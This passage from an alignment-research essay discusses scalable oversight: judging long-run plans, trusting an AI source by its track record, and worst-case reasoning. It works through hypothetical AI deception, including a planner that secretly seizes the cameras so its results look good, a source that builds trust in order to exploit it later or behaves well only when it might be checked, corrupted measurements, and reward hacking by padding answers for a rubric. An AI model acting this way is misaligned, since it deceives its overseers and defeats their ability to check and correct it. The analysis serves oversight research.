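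None of this covers the choice of which problem to work on, as Jaffe and Sherburn say. They also had an AI model examine 540 of the solutions for novelty, and it found no component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either. Judging a proposal to spend five years on an unfamiliar idea is very different. That judgment has no certificate until the idea works, and a failure may show only that the team was unlucky or stopped too soon.

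*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar division. It expresses the most optimism about automating safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and hope that this research will help with the more conceptual kind. That order seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which experiments bear on the conceptual question, and that decision is a judgment about a research direction.

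### Plans whose effects come too late

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up many of the things the system could do for them. Building the accelerator at least shows them whether it works, but when a plan's main effects take thirty years, they have to decide on it long before the outcome can help them.

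A judgment can be feasible to spell out even when it covers a huge number of possible futures. Suppose a government is considering a reservoir, and each of the next thirty years may be dry, normal or wet, which gives about 206 trillion possible sequences. If past years affect the future only through how much water is left, a computer can work through the plan one year at a time. With 1,000 possible water levels, it needs a table of only 90,000 entries. An overseer can check any entry and rerun the whole calculation.

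The table doesn't show whether rainfall will follow the same pattern in thirty years, or whether the reservoir will encourage people to build homes in a place that later floods. An experienced planner may predict such things well after hundreds of past projects, and a model trained on thousands may predict them better. Someone can spell out part of this judgment by comparing what happened at similar reservoirs, but deciding how similar they are is another learned evaluation, and the most important future event may have no precedent.

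Judging a long-run plan is harder when an AI system searches for the plan. In one of the failure stories in *My research methodology*, people choose between plans by watching videos of the predicted results. The system understands the world better than they do, so it finds a plan that secretly gains control of the cameras and makes every video they could check look wonderful. Of the judgments considered here, judging long-run plans is the most likely to stay infeasible to spell out, because it combines several of the difficulties above. The plans have no certificate, judging them relies on knowledge from a mass of examples, and the system being overseen may have chosen the case.

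### Trusting a source by its record

When overseers can't check a claim, they usually fall back on how often the source has been right. People trusted Ramanujan's unproved formulas partly because so many of his others had turned out to be true. If a source gets 300 independent claims right in a row, an overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate on claims of that kind is below about 1%. Reaching the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims.

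Christiano has defended this kind of trust, even for claims that nobody can check. When a source has a good record, "this source tells the truth" is a simpler explanation than "this source tells the truth only when someone can check". Without a reason to believe the more complicated explanation, we can reasonably trust the source's new claims too.

In Christiano's account, judging a source by its track record fails when its answers don't reveal something going on inside it. The worst example is a source that tells the truth to gain trust it plans to exploit later. Suppose an overseer starts out 90% sure that a source is reliable, with a 9% chance that it is careless and right only nine times out of ten, and a 1% chance that it is waiting for an opportunity to exploit trust. After 300 correct answers, the overseer can practically rule out carelessness. But the chance that the source is waiting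 has risen slightly, to 1.1%, and more correct answers would not lower it, because a waiting source would give the same answers as a reliable one.

Surprise checks help if the source can't tell which answers the overseer will verify. An overseer might spend a week verifying one ordinary claim in a hundred, and a dishonest source would have to behave well on all of them. But a capable model can presumably recognise that nobody will verify a thirty-year forecast this week. To rule out the possibility that the source behaves well only when it might be checked, the overseer would need to know how it produces its answers. Researchers are trying to make this possible by explaining networks from their weights.

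Refusing to trust such a source also has a drawback. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano considers a model that recommends a business plan based on intuition. Users who ignore such advice may fall further and further behind competitors who take it. Users who follow it can oversee the model only through measured results, and a capable model may learn to corrupt the measurements.

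### How bad a case to plan for

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give these failures before anyone has seen one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects a training method as soon as someone can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails.

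The best argument for this standard is that nobody knows what future networks will learn, so a method that works only because of how today's networks behave could stop working without warning. The standard also speeds up research, since thinking of one counterexample is usually easier than finding out what a method does in practice. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up.

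A story still has to be consistent with the facts, so Christiano discarded one in which the AI system simulated the world almost atom by atom, because a computer can't simulate itself in such detail. A less extreme version survived. He put the chance of finding a method that passes the test at 25 to 50%. If the search fails, he expects it to reveal simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable, which would be useful to know.

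Others want a method that is good enough to work in practice. Christiano attributes this attitude to his former colleague Geoffrey Irving and calls it the more typical one. Circuit checking is a good argument for it. An engineer who judged SAT solvers by their worst case would never have used them on the hundreds of circuits where they work well. A commenter on Christiano's post makes the same point about bridges. Most of the bridges that someone could design would fall down, but nearly all newly finished bridges stay up. Another commenter replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, while nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. Christiano himself thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

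Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), explains part of the disagreement by separating two situations. If a hostile AI system proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the system will probably find a dangerous action that they miss, even if such actions are rare, because it is searching for them. In training, by contrast, gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models, so the chance that it produces one depends on how common they are among the models it could find.

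Oversight during training doesn't quite fit either situation. Gradient descent reinforces whatever wins the judge's approval, as debate does, but without any intent to fool the judge. Suppose one answer in a thousand hides its error so well that the judge always accepts it, while the judge accepts 70% of the others. If each round of training reweights answers in proportion to how often the judge accepts them, answers with hidden errors make up more than half after 20 rounds. A sample of the untrained model's answers would have contained very few of them.

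The evidence for the general mechanism includes models that learned to imitate the judge in their solutions and models that learned to pad their answers to satisfy a rubric. A stronger judge or a length limit could reduce these crude tricks. Researchers haven't shown that training then produces deep, hidden errors once the crude tricks stop working. In *TasteVal*, where results determined the score, an AI auditor found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to careful prompts and task design. They also tested finished models, so their result is weak evidence of what training against a fallible judge would do.

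Ordinary cases are therefore a reasonable guide when the system, such as a circuit or a molecule, gains nothing from the overseer's verdict. When the verdict feeds back into training, the frequency of ordinary cases can change, so the overseer has to keep measuring it. If the judge can recognise answers that are too hard to check, the overseer can also remove the pressure toward them by not rewarding them. But, as with fragile arguments in debate, this also loses honest answers that are hard to check, and for long-run plans and new research directions those may be the answers people most want.
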